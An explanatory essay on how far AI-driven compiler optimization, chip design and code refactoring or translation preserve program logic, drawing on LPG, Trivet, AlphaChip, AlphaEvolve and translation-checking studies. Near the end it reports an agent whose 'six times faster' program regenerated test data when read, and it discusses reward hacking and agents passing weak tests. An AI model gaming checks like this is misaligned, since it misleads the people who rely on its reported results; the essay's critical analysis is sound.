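LPG, the system from Liao and colleagues that turns a single small improvement into a general rule, does test for speed. After Alive2 accepts a rule, LPG estimates how many basic processor operations the original and new versions need, and keeps the rule only if the new version needs fewer. One of the improvements it started from replaces the condition `(16 & (2 << x)) != 0` with `x == 3`. The two are equivalent because shifting 2 left by x places gives a power of two, which overlaps with 16 only when x is 3. LPG's general rule allows any two powers of two in place of 2 and 16, and replaces 3 with the difference between their exponents. Hydra, an earlier tool that searches without a language model, found a rule that kept the 3 and worked only when one constant was eight times the other. Of 81 integer optimizations, LPG successfully generalized 74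 and Hydra 35.

LPG did worse on floating-point numbers, the format computers use for fractions, succeeding on 12 of 16 optimizations. Rules from ordinary algebra often fail for these numbers. Even replacing x + 0 with x is wrong if x is negative zero, because the sum is positive zero. Alive2 caught several such errors by producing counterexamples. In one case it couldn't determine whether the optimization was correct, because it didn't fully support two of the functions involved.

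LPG also has a fallback for timeouts that weakens its guarantee. If Alive2 runs out of time on a rule for 32-bit integers, LPG halves all the widths and tries again, repeating this until Alive2 returns a result or the widths can't be reduced further. A rule that passes only at 8 bits hasn't been proved at 32 bits and may be wrong there. For example, replacing x × 16 × 16 with 0 is correct for 8-bit integers but not for 32-bit ones. A stricter system would reject the rule when Alive2 timed out.

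Trivet, the system in which a language model fills in Lean proofs, reduces the need for such compromises. In one example from Liao and colleagues, the task is to prove that dividing x by y, rounding down and multiplying by y again never gives more than x. Alive2 couldn't prove this for 32-bit integers in two hours, because its solver breaks multiplication and division into individual bits. Trivet proved it in 339 seconds, using the kind of algebraic argument a person would use. On easy cases Alive2 is faster, taking less than a second where Trivet takes about eight minutes. It makes sense to try Alive2 first and use Trivet for whatever Alive2 can't prove.

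Trivet decided all but one of 148 transformations, and the exception shows how small a change of logic can be. The old code started at zero and added x n times in a loop, while the new code returned x × n. The two agree for all ordinary numbers. But if n is 0 and x is poison, LLVM's meaningless value, the old code skips the loop and returns 0, while the new code returns poison. The change is therefore invalid, but the model used up its five attempts without finding the counterexample. Trivet also can't yet handle floating-point numbers or memory operations, and it accepts only one simple form of loop, so it still can't check much of what real programs do.

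### Could a model replace the compiler?

Pike, in *AI Won't Eat Compilers*, argues that language models won't replace compilers, for three reasons. First, developers run compilers so often that even one wrong result in a billion would be too many, and Pike sees no way for a language model to come close to that. GitHub alone ran about 15,000 build jobs an hour in 2023, so a compiler that was right 99.9% of the time would spoil about 15 of them every hour. Second, conventional compilers need less computing power. A laptop can compile the 20,000 lines of the Lua language in about 35 seconds of processor time, without a data center. Third, engineers can examine a conventional compiler's many small passes one by one, but nobody can trace a model's bad code to a particular step.

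These are strong objections to using a model as the compiler, but they have much less force against a model that only proposes changes. Reliability then depends on the checker. Singh and colleagues' model made mistakes on 19 programs, and the system sent every one back. Pike's objection about cost still applies to their system, because it calls the model for every function it compiles. LPG needs the model only once per rule, and an ordinary compiler can then apply the rule billions of times without calling the model again. The black-box objection is weaker too, because a rule is a line or two of algebra that an engineer can read. When Liao and colleagues posted one of LPG's rules in a discussion of a missed optimization, an LLVM maintainer confirmed that it was correct and general without needing to know how the model had found it.

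Pike expects models to help in roughly this way, and suggests as a challenge that they generate optimizations together with proofs. LPG and Trivet each do part of that. But Pike also considers it infeasible for a language model to write compiler code on demand, a claim that has proved less accurate.

### A compiler written by agents

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, early 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch. They produced 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, at a cost of almost $20,000 in model use. The compiler can build the Linux kernel for three families of processor, although on one of them it relies on GCC for an early stage of booting. Even with every optimization turned on, it produces slower code than GCC does with none.

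Carlini used no proofs and put most of the effort into the tests, reasoning that Claude would solve the wrong problem if they were flawed. The agents worked against existing compiler test suites and real programs such as the database SQLite. The finished compiler passes 99% of the tests in most of those suites. For the kernel, Carlini used GCC as a reference, with a script that compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault was probably in the files compiled with the new compiler, and the agents could narrow it down by compiling some of those files with GCC instead.

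Random testing soon found faults that these tests had missed. In a trial posted on the project's GitHub page, the compiler produced wrong code for 14 of 101 programs generated by Csmith and 5 of 101 generated by YARPGen, a newer tool. Regehr (2026), who helped create both tools, then reduced each failing program to a few lines and asked OpenAI's Codex to fix the compiler. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 tests with each tool found no more faults. Codex went badly wrong once, because the reduced program contained undefined behaviour and so had no correct result. Regehr noticed and discarded that work.

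A clean run of 200,000 tests is good evidence, but it falls far short of Pike's standard. If the tests are independent, it shows with 95% confidence that the compiler fails on fewer than about one in 67,000 programs of the kind the tool generates. Showing a failure rate below one in a billion would take about three billion clean tests. The compiler may also fail more often on other kinds of program. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) point out that after Csmith had stopped finding bugs in GCC and LLVM, other techniques still found large numbers of them, because every generator misses some bugs.

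Tests on valid programs also can't show whether a compiler rejects invalid ones. In an example from Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, GCC reports incompatible types and stops, while the Claude-written compiler produces a program anyway.

This project gave AI a much larger role than Alive2 and LPG do. Nobody has to trust a model that proposes an optimization if a prover accepts the result. But when agents write the whole compiler and only tests check it, the compiler becomes part of the trusted base of every program built with it. Regehr did not want to understand the compiler's code, and judged Codex's fixes only by whether they seemed to work. Translation validation could in principle remove the need to trust the compiler.

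### A compiler that compiles itself

Chlipala, who proposed testing specifications against a hostile implementer, has also considered a compiler that improves itself over many rounds. The argument for its safety is a proof by induction:

1. Someone proves that the first compiler is correct, meaning that whatever program it compiles, the output behaves as the source does.
2. The compiler then compiles its own source code. By step 1, the result behaves as that source does, so it is also a correct compiler.
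3. The new compiler can compile the same source again, and the same reasoning applies to the result, however many rounds follow.

CompCert can't do this, because it compiles C but its developers wrote it mostly in Rocq's own language. CakeML, another verified compiler, can.

The argument depends on a proof at the start, because errors would accumulate under a check that was only usually right. If each round had a 0.1% chance of introducing a fault, the chance of completing 1,000 rounds without one would be only 37%. The proof relies on accurate definitions of the source language and the machine, and on a sound proof checker. It must also cover the compiler that actually runs, because a backdoor in the first executable can copy itself into every later one, as Ken Thompson showed in 1984.

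The induction also assumes that the compiler's source code stays the same. If an AI adds an optimization to that source, the old theorem guarantees only that the compiler will translate the addition faithfully, including any mistakes in it. The new source needs its own proof before the next round, although that proof can often reuse the old proofs for the parts that haven't changed.

If the source stays the same and the first compiler always gives the same output for the same input, the second compiler behaves identically to the first. It therefore compiles the source into an exact copy of itself, and improvement stops after one round. Further improvement requires a specification that lets the compiler choose among many correct outputs. For example, a compiler that searches for fast code for ten minutes could search more widely once it was faster itself, and so find a better version in the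 next round. Chlipala wants to allow this freedom, but warns that a compiler could use its choices or its running time to leak secrets without violating the theorem.

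## How well does the boundary hold in chip design?

Chip designers check their tools' output more thoroughly than most programmers check a compiler's, because nobody can patch a circuit's wiring after it is made. In 1994 users found that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong because a table inside it lacked five entries, and Intel took a $475 million charge, mostly to replace the chips. Verification now takes an estimated 60–70% of a chip's development cost and schedule, according to Zheng and colleagues, and verification teams peak at more than 14 engineers on average, compared with about 12 for design teams. AI has therefore entered a field that already had a check at nearly every step.

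### From requirements to layout

Take a controller for the traffic lights where a farm road meets a highway. One requirement is that the farm road's light stays green for six ticks of the controller's clock. An engineer turns such requirements into a description at the *register-transfer level* (RTL), usually in a language called Verilog. RTL code defines what each register will hold after the next tick, given the present inputs and register values. Tools then do most of the remaining work:

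| Step | What the engineer or tool may choose | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements to RTL | How the controller counts, and which states it passes through | Simulation, and properties that engineers write for tools to test or prove |
| RTL to netlist (synthesis) | Which gates to use and how to combine them | Equivalence checking against the RTL |
| Placement | Where each component goes | Timing analysis |
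| Clock network and routing | How the clock signal reaches the registers, and the path of each wire | Timing analysis, and equivalence checking again if the tool added or replaced gates |
| Final layout | Small repairs to the shapes | Design rules, and layout against schematic |

The layout-against-schematic check identifies the transistors and wires from the shapes on each layer of the finished drawing, rebuilds the circuit, and compares it with the netlist. This catches errors such as a missing wire or an accidental connection. Design rules concern manufacturing. For example, they require a minimum distance between two wires on the same layer, because wires that are too close may merge in the factory.

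Timing analysis is necessary because RTL code is written as if every signal arrives before the next clock tick. Suppose the clock ticks once per nanosecond, and a signal between two registers takes 0.60 nanoseconds to pass through gates and 0.25 to pass through wires. If the signal must reach the second register at least 0.05 nanoseconds before the tick, there are 0.10 nanoseconds to spare, which engineers call *slack*. If a poor placement lengthens the wires and raises their delay to 0.45 nanoseconds, the slack falls to −0.10. The register may then store the wrong value, so the chip no longer does what the netlist describes, even though the netlist hasn't changed. A timing analyser adds up the worst-case delays along every path instead of simulating particular inputs, so it covers all inputs, as long as its delay figures for the gates and wires are right.

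If all these checks pass, the layout does what the RTL describes, so the RTL is the specification and everything after it is implementation. The first step, writing RTL from English requirements, has much weaker checks because a solver can't compare the two. If the engineer's counter runs from 0 to 6 instead of 0 to 5, the farm road's light will stay green for seven ticks, and every later check can still pass.

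### Placement as pure optimization

Placement is the clearest case of pure optimization. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) defines the input to placement as a netlist, which gives the size of each component and the connections between them, and the output as a position for each component. Because a placer outputs only positions, it can't change the netlist by adding a gate or altering a connection. It can still produce a layout that is too slow or impossible to wire, but timing analysis and routing will expose those faults.

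The placer's task is hard mainly because of *macros*, large ready-made blocks such as memories. With 100 macros and 1,000 possible positions, there are about 10^298 arrangements. Google's AlphaChip searches them with reinforcement learning, which means that it learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, describe the procedure:

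1. The software divides the chip's area into a grid and groups the small components, called standard cells, into clusters.
2. AlphaChip places the macros one at a time, each at the centre of a grid cell.
3. A conventional method then positions the clusters, treating the connections roughly as springs that pull components together.
4. The software calculates a cost for the whole layout, and AlphaChip receives the negative of that cost as its reward.

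The cost has the form

cost = wirelength + λ × congestion + γ × density,

where λ and γ are weights chosen by people. To estimate the wirelength of a connection, the software draws the smallest rectangle around the points to be joined and adds its width and height. For points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4), that gives 3 + 4 = 7. Congestion measures how far the wires crowd the available routes, and density measures how tightly the components are packed. Wirelength alone would reward piling everything in one spot, so the other two terms push the components apart.

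AlphaChip optimizes a score that only approximates the speed, power and area of the finished chip, which take much longer to calculate. It could therefore find layouts that score well but perform badly. That would be reward hacking, but it would make the chip slower or increase its power use without changing its logic.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

Google researchers reported in *Nature* in 2021 that their method, now called AlphaChip, took under six hours to produce layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in every generation of its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an AI chip, since 2020, and that in three of those generations they had shorter wires than its engineers' layouts. Google also used AlphaChip for its Axion processors, and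 the chip company MediaTek extended the method for its own designs.

Critics argue that older methods do better. A 2022 study inside Google made this claim about *simulated annealing*, which starts with a layout and repeatedly tries small random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every improvement, and it accepts a change that worsens the layout's score by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. A change that worsens the score by 1 has a 37% chance of acceptance when T is 1, but less than 1% when T is 0.2. Early on, this lets the search escape from layouts that no single small change can improve.

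Cheng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in an independent test. In 2024 Google's researchers objected that this test had not been through peer review, and raised four technical problems. The critics have since revised their work to address them:

| Objection | What Cheng and colleagues did |
|---|---|
| AlphaChip had no practice on other designs | Started from the trained model that Google released in August 2024, and separately trained versions of their own |
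| Training may have stopped too early | Doubled training from 200 to 400 rounds, with up to two more attempts on the largest designs |
| The test designs used old manufacturing processes | Added designs for two 7-nanometre processes |
| AlphaChip had too little computing power | Increased the processes that collect training data from 26 to 256 |

They also improved the simulated annealing, which reached up to 26% lower stand-in cost than their earlier version in the same time, with a quarter of the computing resources. They used a commercial tool to measure the power, speed and area of fully wired layouts, so as not to rely on the stand-in cost alone. Annealing and human experts still outperformed AlphaChip while using far fewer resources.

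The two sides tested different designs. Google's evidence comes from TPU blocks that outsiders can't examine, and comparing AlphaChip with Google's own engineers doesn't show how well good annealing would have done on the same blocks. Cheng and colleagues used public designs and published their scripts, so anyone licensed to use the commercial tools can repeat the tests. But AlphaChip may do better on TPU blocks after training on earlier ones, and Google had not released all of its data and code by November 2025. The public evidence favours the critics, but it doesn't show how well AlphaChip works inside Google.

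This dispute matters little for the boundary between implementation and logic. Every method in the comparison starts from a fixed netlist, and neither side claims that a layout changed what a chip computes. If the critics are right, some of Google's chips may be a little slower or larger than necessary.

AI agents now do layout jobs in which they could also make a wrong connection. *AMS-IO-Bench and AMS-IO-Agent* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that lays out the ring of input and output connections around a chip from instructions in ordinary language. Over 70% of its layouts passed both the design rules and the comparison with the schematic, and the team had one manufactured. The checks rejected the rest, so those errors only wasted time. *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a similar job, with 145 tasks that include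 repairing design-rule violations left by conventional tools.

### AlphaEvolve's changes to TPU circuits

The boundary is harder to keep when AI edits the RTL, because every later step treats the RTL as the specification. The usual equivalence check compares the netlist with the new RTL, so it will pass a netlist that reproduces a mistake in that RTL. Engineers also have to compare the new RTL with the old to check that the logic hasn't changed.

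The best-known case involves AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent that Novikov, Vũ and colleagues introduced in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains how it works. A programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores results. Language models propose changes, the evaluator tests them, and only correct programs with top scores go back into the pool for further changes. People define the task and the test, and the AI searches for better implementations.

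Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (May 2025) reports that the company's AI agent rewrote the Verilog for an arithmetic circuit used in matrix multiplication. The agent removed unnecessary bits from the circuit, which engineers had already highly optimized, and Google put the new version into an upcoming TPU.

Suppose a circuit multiplies pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds up 128 of the products. The largest possible product is 255 × 255 = 65,025, so the largest total is 8,323,200. That fits in 23 bits, which can hold numbers up to 8,388,607. If the original circuit keeps the total in 32 bits, an optimizer can remove nine of them without affecting any result. But if the circuit may have to add 256 products, the largest total is 16,646,400, and the same edit would make some results wrong, so the check has to include the correct limit on the number of products.

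A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the agent had become a regular tool for designing TPUs. In it, Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, said the agent had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next-generation TPUs.

Neither announcement shows the circuit or gives the area or power saved, and both may concern the same circuit. The company wrote in 2025 that such a proposal "must pass robust verification methods" to confirm that the circuit still works correctly, but did not name the methods. They could include a proof that the old and new RTL are equivalent, extensive simulation, or both. The 2026 announcement does not describe any verification of the circuit.

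The verification method matters more for a counterintuitive design than for a simple removal of bits. To handle large circuits, solvers rely on matching internal signals between the old and new designs, and an unfamiliar design may have few matches. Google has strong commercial reasons to verify its chips carefully, but outsiders can't tell from these announcements whether anyone proved that the logic stayed the same.

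### When tests are the only guard

More is public about academic systems, and many of them rely on tests. Hsin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *EvolVE*, have language models rewrite Verilog repeatedly and score each version by

score = −(area × latency) / η if it passes every test, and a large penalty otherwise,

where latency is how long the circuit takes and η is a scaling constant. Compared with reference designs by entrants in a Taiwanese chip-design contest, the system's circuits had a product of power, delay and area that was 17% lower on average, and 66% lower for a circuit that compresses data.

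This score puts correctness first, but only for tested cases, so a version that saves area by mishandling an untested input ranks above a correct one. The reference designs can be wrong too. Hsin and colleagues found inconsistencies between the problem descriptions and reference designs in VerilogEval, a widely used set of Verilog problems, and had to correct them.

*ChiProgramBench* (2026) makes the tests harder to exploit by hiding them. Agents get a circuit that they can run but not inspect, and must build an efficient replacement. A submission earns up to 0.5 points for correct behaviour, and earns points for speed, power and area only if it passes every hidden test. A replacement that passes 99% of the tests therefore gets 0.495 points, however small it is, while the reference design gets 1. The benchmark also checks the tests themselves by including deliberately broken circuits that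 they must reject.

### Circuits with complex timing

The boundary also falls in a different place in hardware than in most software. A compiler is usually allowed to change how long a program takes, but in a clocked circuit the tick on which an output appears usually counts as observable behaviour, because other circuits read the output on that tick. A traffic light that stays green for seven ticks instead of six has different logic, even if it shows the same colours in the same order.

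In *Rethinking LLM-Based RTL Code Optimization Via Timing Logic Metamorphosis*, Xu, Li and Wang (2025) tested GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both long superseded, on 153 circuits. They made a more complicated version of each circuit, for example by splitting one state of a traffic-light controller into three that together last as long. After confirming that the two versions were equivalent, they asked the models to optimize both without changing their function. A good optimizer should do equally well on both.

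On ordinary logic, Claude did much better than the conventional tool Yosys, whose results for the complicated versions had 4.67 times as many wires as its results for the originals. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models do no better than conventional tools on complex timing, but their figures are more mixed. For complicated versions of circuits with complex sequences of states, GPT-4's results had 7.93 times the area of Yosys's results for the originals, Yosys's had 2.93 times, and Claude's had 0.55 times.

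These figures measure the size, delay and power of the optimized circuits, not whether they still worked. Claude's circuits might be small because they were optimized well or because they lack something necessary. GPT-4 shortened delays by inserting registers into paths between existing ones, but an extra register makes a signal arrive a clock cycle late unless the model adjusts the rest of the circuit. The experiment relied only on an instruction in the prompt to preserve the logic. An equivalence check on the results would have enforced it.

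### Adding proofs

Xiong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CKTFORMALIZER*, try to provide stronger guarantees. Their agent, which uses the model GPT-5.6-sol, writes circuits in a hardware language built inside the proof assistant Lean. Software then translates the circuits into SystemVerilog, an extended form of Verilog. To show that an optimized circuit is equivalent to the original, the agent has to prove that

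for every input stream x and tick t, if H(x, t) then original(x, t) = revised(x, t),

where H contains the assumptions about how the circuit starts and resets. Unlike a bounded check, such a proof has no limit on the number of ticks.

In a trial on 30 problems, the agent completed 16 proofs when it had to write each one in a single attempt, and 19 when Lean showed it what remained to be proved after each step. The agent wrote both the circuit and the formal specification and proved that they matched; the trial didn't compare circuits before and after optimization. If the agent misunderstood the English description in the same way both times, the proof would still succeed. The 19 proofs therefore support one premise of the case for oversight, that the artifact conforms to its specification, but not the premise that people understand and control that specification.

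The proofs cover only the Lean version of a circuit, not the SystemVerilog that other tools turn into gates. Nobody has proved the translation from Lean to SystemVerilog correct, so its correctness has to be assumed. Lean's ordinary type checks catch mistakes such as adding an 8-bit number to a 16-bit one, but they don't establish that a circuit works. A divider and a memory circuit passed these checks and then failed in simulation.

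In a separate experiment, the agent optimized 54 circuits that had passed simulation. It reduced the area of 31, one of them by 58.6%. The system kept a new version only if it passed simulation and improved the measurements, and otherwise restored the previous one. It checked the logic by simulation but did not prove it correct. In another test, when the agent concentrated on area, one circuit remained 0.37 nanoseconds too slow for its clock. With feedback on timing, the agent produced a version with 0.35 nanoseconds to spare.

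The study also shows that the final layout checks reveal little about logic. On the hardest set of problems, 68 circuits passed simulation as RTL. After layout, 66 of them satisfied the design rules and matched their netlists, but only 19 passed gate-level simulation. Some of these failures may come from tests that depend on details synthesis legitimately removes. Circuits written directly in SystemVerilog also did badly on this set, while all the circuits from another set passed. Formally checking each netlist against its RTL would show whether the logic had changed.

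### From specification to finished layout

*IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) is a benchmark that gives AI agents responsibility for the whole design process, from specification to layout. It has 24 digital tasks and nine analog ones, in which circuits handle continuously varying signals. Agents choose the architecture, component sizes and sequence of tools, and independent software then tests the function and physical properties of the result. In 396 runs by six agents, 25.0% of the final digital designs and 35.2% of the analog ones qualified.

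Some of the other designs may have had correct logic, since a design could also fail on timing or layout. Agents struggled to predict how a choice at one stage would affect another and to repair faults that the tools had already diagnosed. They also lost workable designs while trying to improve them. A simple rule that restores the last version to pass every check would prevent some of these losses. The results show that current agents are unreliable designers, but that automatic checks can reject their failed designs before anyone manufactures them.

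Nvidia and ChipAgents, a startup that sells AI agents for chip design, released another benchmark in October 2026. The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. ChipAgents' chief executive, William Wang, said the company had made the test harder on purpose.

### What commercial agents may change

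Companies nevertheless sell agents with wide responsibilities. Siemens (2026) says that its Fuse EDA AI Agent, launched in March, coordinates work from writing and verifying RTL through placement and routing to the final physical checks. Synopsys's AgentEngineer also covers design and verification (Design & Reuse, *Inside Synopsys’ AgentEngineer*). ChipAgents has deployed its agents at more than 120 semiconductor companies, including MediaTek and Micron, according to Electronics360's *ChipAgents garners 120 chip deployments for Agentic AI* (2026). These agents plan and carry out tasks themselves instead of only suggesting code to an engineer.

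These products are therefore not limited to optimizing a fixed specification. An agent that only places components can't alter the RTL, but one that also writes RTL can alter the reference for every later tool. In Electronic Design's *Why AI-Driven Chip Design Requires Physics-Aware Co-Optimization* (2026), Solaiman Rahim of ChipAgents argues that AI should account for the physical chip while optimizing a design. This could produce better chips, since a small change to the RTL can sometimes remove a long wire that no placement could shorten. But if an agent may edit the RTL whenever the layout is difficult, the RTL is no longer a fixed specification. Engineers would have to keep an approved version that the agent can't edit and check every later version against it.

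Siemens says its customers need continuous validation of these agents against deterministic references. This validation helps most in the later steps, which have an exact RTL description or netlist to compare against. When an agent writes both the RTL and its tests, agreement between them is weaker evidence that the design is correct. Zheng and colleagues warn that AI-written tests and properties can pass every available tool's checks without capturing what the designers intended. For example, a traffic-light controller that wrongly counts seven ticks will pass a test that makes the same mistake.

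## How well does the boundary hold when AI refactors or translates code?

Refactoring means restructuring code without changing its observable behaviour, usually to make it easier to read or maintain. Examples include renaming a variable, splitting a long function in two and moving a function to another file. Refactoring is the weakest of the classic cases because there is usually nothing definite to check the result against. A compiler has a language standard and a chip tool has the RTL, but most ordinary software has no written specification, so the old program and its tests stand in for one. Programmers can run the old program on any input to see what it does, but this doesn't tell them which parts of that behaviour matter, and the tests cover what someone thought mattered for only a few inputs. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (Gheyi, Melo and colleagues,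 2026) cites earlier research in which many developers' tests didn't adequately exercise the code that a refactoring had changed.

### Rules and their preconditions

Programming environments such as Eclipse and IntelliJ IDEA have long offered automatic refactorings. Each one is a fixed transformation with *preconditions*, which a program must meet for the change to be safe. For example, before moving part of a class into a new class, the tool checks that no existing class has the new name. If a precondition fails, the tool does not make the change.

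A complete set of preconditions is hard to write because features of a programming language interact in unexpected ways. *Bugs in the Shadows* (2025) recounts that Tokuda and Batory found that the preconditions proposed by Opdyke, a pioneer of the field, did not guarantee that behaviour stays the same. It also reports that researchers analysed 518 bugs in three popular Java tools and found 130 new bugs in the latest versions. *Diagnosing Refactoring Dangers* (2024) points out that preconditions can also be too strict, which makes the tool reject correct changes.

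One of the bugs that Gheyi and colleagues describe involves a few lines like these:

```java
if (hasItems)
    print(items[0]);
else
    print("ok");
```

When `hasItems` is false and the `items` list is empty, this prints "ok". A developer asked IntelliJ IDEA to move the whole `if` statement into a new function, and the tool replaced it with a call like `show(hasItems, items[0])`. Java works out a function's arguments before calling it, so the new program tries to read the first item of an empty list and crashes. Even experienced IntelliJ developers didn't understand the problem when they first read the bug report.

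Gheyi and colleagues collected 226 reported bugs of this kind. In 185 of them, the tool produced code that didn't compile, which is hard to miss. In the other 41, the code compiled but behaved differently from the original. GPT-5.4 recognized 93.8% of the 226 as faulty, although a compiler alone would have caught 82%. Since every case was faulty, the score doesn't measure how often the model would reject a correct refactoring.

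A language model that rewrites code freely has no preconditions, so it can make changes that no fixed rule covers. In *SysLLMatic*, Peng, Gupte and colleagues (2025) used language models to speed up large Java applications and reduced delays by a factor of 1.54 on average, compared with 1.01 for compiler optimizations. One application ran 3.62 times faster after the system divided its work into parts that could run in parallel. But nobody has worked out in advance when such a change is safe, so the only safeguard is checking the result.

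### Replacing a list with a set

Suppose a shop's program has a function that returns a list with the name on each of today's orders, earliest first: Mia, Ben, Mia, Zoe. Other parts of the program use it to check whether a customer has ordered. With a list, the computer compares names one at a time, so a million names can take a million comparisons. To speed this up, an AI might return a set instead. With a set, the computer calculates where a name would be stored and looks only there, so a lookup usually takes about the same time regardless of how many names there are. But a set keeps only one copy of each name, and in Python it doesn't preserve their order.

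| What the caller does | Result with the list | Result with the set |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether Zoe has ordered | Yes | Yes, and faster |
| Counts the orders | 4 | 3 |
| Prints the names | Mia, Ben, Mia, Zoe | Ben, Mia and Zoe, in an order that can differ from one run to the next |

The change is an optimization if every caller only checks who has ordered, but if any caller counts orders, it changes the logic and makes the shop's totals wrong.

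Hyrum's law, named after the software engineer Hyrum Wright, is that once a system has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, including those the documentation doesn't guarantee. In the shop, such a caller might be a warehouse script that packs parcels in the order of the list, or a marketing tool that treats a repeated name as a sign of a loyal customer. An AI that sees only the file it is editing cannot detect either one.

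Taken literally, the law would forbid all optimization, because users can observe running time and some program may rely on a delay. People therefore have to decide which behaviours count. If they haven't, the cautious choice is to keep the list as the result and use a set only for lookups. In an experiment from *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026), an agent made a similar change. The old function removed duplicates from a list by filtering and rebuilding it after every insertion. The new one uses a set internally, and the agent proved that it always returns the same list as the old one.

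### How often AI refactorings preserve behaviour

Most studies judge AI refactorings by running the existing tests. In *From Human to Machine Refactoring* (2026), GPT-4o refactored a set of Python classes ten times, and about eight in ten of the classes passed all their tests in every run. In *RefactorAssist*, Cordeiro, Noei and Zou (2026) tested four models on code from ten open-source Java projects. GPT-4o did best, with 80.8% of its refactorings passing. Giving the models examples made little difference.

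Cordeiro and colleagues also examined why refactorings failed. The most common cause, at 24.3%, was that the model misunderstood the surrounding code or invented things that weren't there. Inconsistent renaming accounted for 15.3%. In another 13.7% of failures, the model added functionality or variables, though the task was only to reorganize existing code. The team then built an agent that reads the error messages and retries up to ten times. Together with some simple automatic fixes, this raised the pass rate from 68.4% to as much as 94.2%.

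That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the agent stops as soon as the tests pass. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) measured how much tests miss. Dristi and Dwyer asked six models to simplify or speed up short Python programs, and told them to return the original if they couldn't change it safely. They then ran the old and new versions on 1,000 or 2,000 automatically generated inputs, which is called differential fuzzing. Of 3,538 refactorings, 933 (26%) gave a different output on at least one input. The rate ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. Simplifying code was about as risky as speeding it up.

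Of those 933 faulty refactorings, 202 (about 22%) had passed the programs' own tests. The tests missed a similar share of faults in a group of programs with about 21 tests each and in a group with three each, perhaps because many of the extra tests exercised the same paths through the code. Fuzzing can miss differences too, so the true failure rate among the refactorings may be higher.

All of these models are old by late-2026 standards, and current ones probably break less code. But the tests are weak whichever model is used, and a better model working in a loop against them may only get better at passing them. Ye and colleagues mention a system that seemed to make a program six times faster. The new program had stopped storing the test data and was regenerating the values whenever the test read them.

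### Translating C into Rust

Translation is more drastic than refactoring because it changes every line, yet the program's behaviour should stay the same. The most active area is translation from C to Rust, a newer language whose compiler prevents most of the memory errors that cause many security holes. DARPA, the American defence research agency, has a programme to automate this.

*Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) surveys 34 translation systems that use language models. Each system's reported success rate comes from its own automatic check, but only one system's developers had tested whether that check catches translations known to be wrong. For 11 systems, the developers had released both the C and the Rust in a form others could run. Hassnain ran both versions on new inputs, compared every output, and ignored any difference that arose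 where the C had undefined behaviour.

All eleven had released faulty translations. Hassnain found 160 separate defects, and 93 of them produced wrong results or crashes on ordinary inputs. In the three largest sets, 6 of 286, 48 of 305, and 36 of 149 translations were faulty. There are probably more defects, because the tests caught between 20% and 91% of the bugs Hassnain planted, depending on the system.

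The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations. In 81 of these, the check had never compared the two programs on an input that would reveal the fault. One C function computes n(2n − 1), but its Rust translation computes n². For n = 3, the C returns 15 and the Rust returns 9. The system, VERT, had recorded this translation as passing both a fuzzer and a model checker, a tool that examines all inputs within a limit. The model checker's set-up ran the Rust on 12 but allowed the C only 0 or 1, and it never reached the line that compares the results. Comparing the programs at 0 and 1 would not have revealed the fault either, because those are the only two values for which n² and n(2n − 1) are equal.

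In another case, a test printed that it had failed but exited with a success code, and the check read only the exit code. A translated version of `tail`, a standard tool that prints the end of a file, printed the last three lines when the user asked for the last three bytes.

Checks that compared complete outputs did much better. Hassnain found six faulty files in one system's release. The system's fuzzer had rejected all six, but the developers had published them as successes by mistake. Hassnain therefore recommends that developers compare every output on inputs the AI has never seen, and release exactly the version that passed.

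### Proofs instead of tests

Ye and colleagues replaced the tests with proofs. They gave an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol a function written in Lean and asked for a faster version and a proof that the two are equivalent. Lean's checker checked the proof against the original function in a fresh copy of the code, so the agent couldn't alter that function.

The agent found faster versions of 156 out of 189 functions. One function looked for an element that makes up more than half of a list. The original counted every element and then searched the counts. The agent's version stopped as soon as any count passed half the length, which made it 3.74 times faster. Stopping early is safe only if no other element could also pass half, so the agent proved that the counts of two different elements can't add up to more than the length of the list. Most gains were smaller, and the median speed-up across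 all 189 functions was about 12%.

Few real applications exist in Lean, so the team also had agents translate programs from C, C++, Go and Rust. In 17 of these translated applications, the agent produced 92 faster functions, all with proofs. Whole applications ran only 12% faster on average, because the improved functions did only part of the computation.

The proofs start from the Lean version, however, and the translation into Lean was checked only by tests. Across 40 programs, the translations passed 87.68% of the tests that the originals passed. A single agent given the same task for comparison passed 68.17%. Its translations of nine programs failed every test, and its translations of twelve others handled the common cases but missed details of the kind Hyrum's law covers, such as rare combinations of options, malformed inputs and the exact wording of error messages. The optimized Lean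 applications also ran at only about 15% of the originals' speed. For now, a company with a C program can't use this method to get a faster program that provably does the same thing. The method would work best for software already in Lean, and only for functions that don't read files or use the network, because Lean doesn't define what those operations do.

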